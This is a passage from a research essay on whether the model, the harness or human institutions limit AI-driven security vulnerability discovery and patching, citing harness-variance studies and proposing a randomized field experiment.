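The obvious way to separate the model's effect from the harness's is to run several models in each of several harnesses and repeat every combination. Researchers have begun to do this for general tasks, with mixed results. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one benchmark in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. It also cites a comparison in which scores varied by 23.8 points across six harnesses. In its own tests, no harness led consistently across models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites evidence that weaker models are more sensitive to the harness, which would help explain why the security studies seem to disagree.

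There is less evidence from security. *Towards CSI* (2026) tested five security harnesses, all using the same model, on 33 hacking puzzles. No harness was best at every puzzle, and a combination of them solved 19. Such puzzles cannot test the third view, because nobody has to review or install the answer.

An experiment on live work could assign incoming flaws at random to different combinations of model and harness, then follow each flaw until users have installed the repair. It should include code that has already been repaired, to catch systems that flag everything, and vary the number of hours available for expert review. The three views predict different results:

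| If the main limit is | Changing the harness | Changing the model | Adding reviewers and maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Large gain, even with the best models | Smaller gain | Small gain |
| The model | Gain that shrinks as models improve | Large gain | Small gain |
| People and institutions | More findings, few more installed repairs | More findings, few more installed repairs | Large gain in installed repairs |

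The answer may well differ by stage. The model may limit discovery of the subtlest flaws, while people may limit the installation of patches. The experiment would also be more convincing if an independent body ran it, because AISLE sells systems, AI companies sell models, and Akamai sells protection for customers who cannot patch quickly.
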